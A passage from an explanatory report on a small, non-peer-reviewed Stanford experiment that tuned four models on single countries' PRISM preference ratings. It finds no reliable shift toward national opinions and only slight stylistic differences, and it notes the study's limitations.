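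### Whether national opinions carry over

An experiment at Stanford tuned models on single countries' ratings, which Ali and colleagues did not do, though its results seem to have appeared only in a forum post, without peer review. Using ratings from PRISM's unguided conversations, the experiment tuned four copies of a very small model (half a billion parameters) with DPO, one each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each copy learned from about 600 pairs of answers. The researchers then gave the models questions from international opinion surveys to see whether, for example, the Chilean model's answers had moved towards Chilean public opinion.

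There was no reliable sign that tuning a model on one country's preferences brought it closer to that country's opinions. On a scale where 1 means identical opinions, the American and British models were about 0.02 closer to their own country's opinions than to the other countries'. The Mexican model was 0.016 further from its own country's opinions than from the others', and the Chilean model 0.033 further. All four differences were within the margin of error. Every model was closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, which suggests that the original model's leanings mattered more than the tuning.

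The models differed slightly in style. For example, the American model used more colons and the British one used more question marks. A classifier that used 22 such features identified the source of a text only 53% of the time. Always guessing "American" would have been right 52% of the time, because slightly more of the texts came from the American model.

If the result holds for larger models, a country that dominates everyday preference data would influence a model's style more than its political opinions. But the experiment is weak evidence for this. The Chilean and Mexican ratings came from fewer than 70 people per country, all fluent in English. The researchers also counted a two-point difference on PRISM's 100-point slider as a preference, so some of the pairs may have been mostly noise.
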